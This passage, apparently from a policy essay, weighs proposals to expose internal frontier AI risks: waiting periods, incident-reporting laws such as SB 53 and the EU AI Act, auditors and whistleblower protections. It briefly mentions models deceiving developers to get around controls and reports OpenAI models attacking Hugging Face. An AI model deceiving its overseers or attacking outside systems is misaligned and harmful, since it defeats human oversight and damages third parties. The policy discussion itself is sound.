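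*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* proposes requiring a company that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies as well. Rivals have the skill to find a model's faults and a commercial reason to publicise them. But they would also learn what the model can do and could use it to speed up their own research, and the public would find out only what the rivals chose to reveal.

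#### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Amodei thinks even this shorter wait would stop a new model from immediately improving the next one and would give people more time to study the new model, according to a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026).

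In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that such a wait, if it lasted 60 to 90 days, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. With a 14-day wait throughout the same period, the delays would be about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and the longer ones generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. A company could shorten the delay by arguing that a new model was not significantly better than the last.

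Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous abilities, waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to only 84 days.

Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the real delay would be slightly longer.

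A waiting period gives people inside the company time to detect problems, but it doesn't require them to tell anyone. Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and to publicly disclose serious incidents. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all of these requirements. For a warning shot, the duty to disclose incidents probably matters more than the waiting period.

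#### Reporting laws

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

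The law defines an incident narrowly, covering mostly death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report a similar one. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. An official might therefore receive a warning that voters, other companies and foreign governments never see.

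The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A model that an American company uses only for its own research may fall outside the Act, even if it is the most capable in the world.

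Companies can also promise to report more than the law requires. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, as partly an early-warning system. Anthropic promised to publish more detail about how much AI was speeding up its work. Three months later, the public version of its risk report included less about this than the private one. According to Reece, OpenAI's leaders have written about sharing each model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. If companies published that number when their staff first used a model, outsiders could track the internal frontier without access to the model, but they could not use the number to determine whether the model behaved safely.

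#### Auditors and employees

Auditors can notice problems that a company has missed, and people may trust their account more than the company's. Under the White House accord, the six companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, a month before the government's minimum standards for internal controls are due. Because the companies choose the auditors, an auditor may hesitate to criticise a client. Even METR, which Anthropic did not pay, had to accept redactions. If the accord gave auditors full access but no right to publish, it would help companies fix problems, but people outside them would get no warning. The accord is voluntary, so a company could leave it just when an auditor found something serious.

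Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, but thinks lawsuits are not enough on their own. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but usually long after the event, and only if someone already knows enough to sue.

Employees can disclose what a company and its auditors keep quiet. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not protect leaks to newspapers. The protection would be more useful if officials could also ask for the records behind a claim, which nobody could do with the anonymous accounts that Mills reported. Disclosure also depends on an employee noticing the problem in time. OpenAI's staff did not learn that their models had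 attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face announced the attack.
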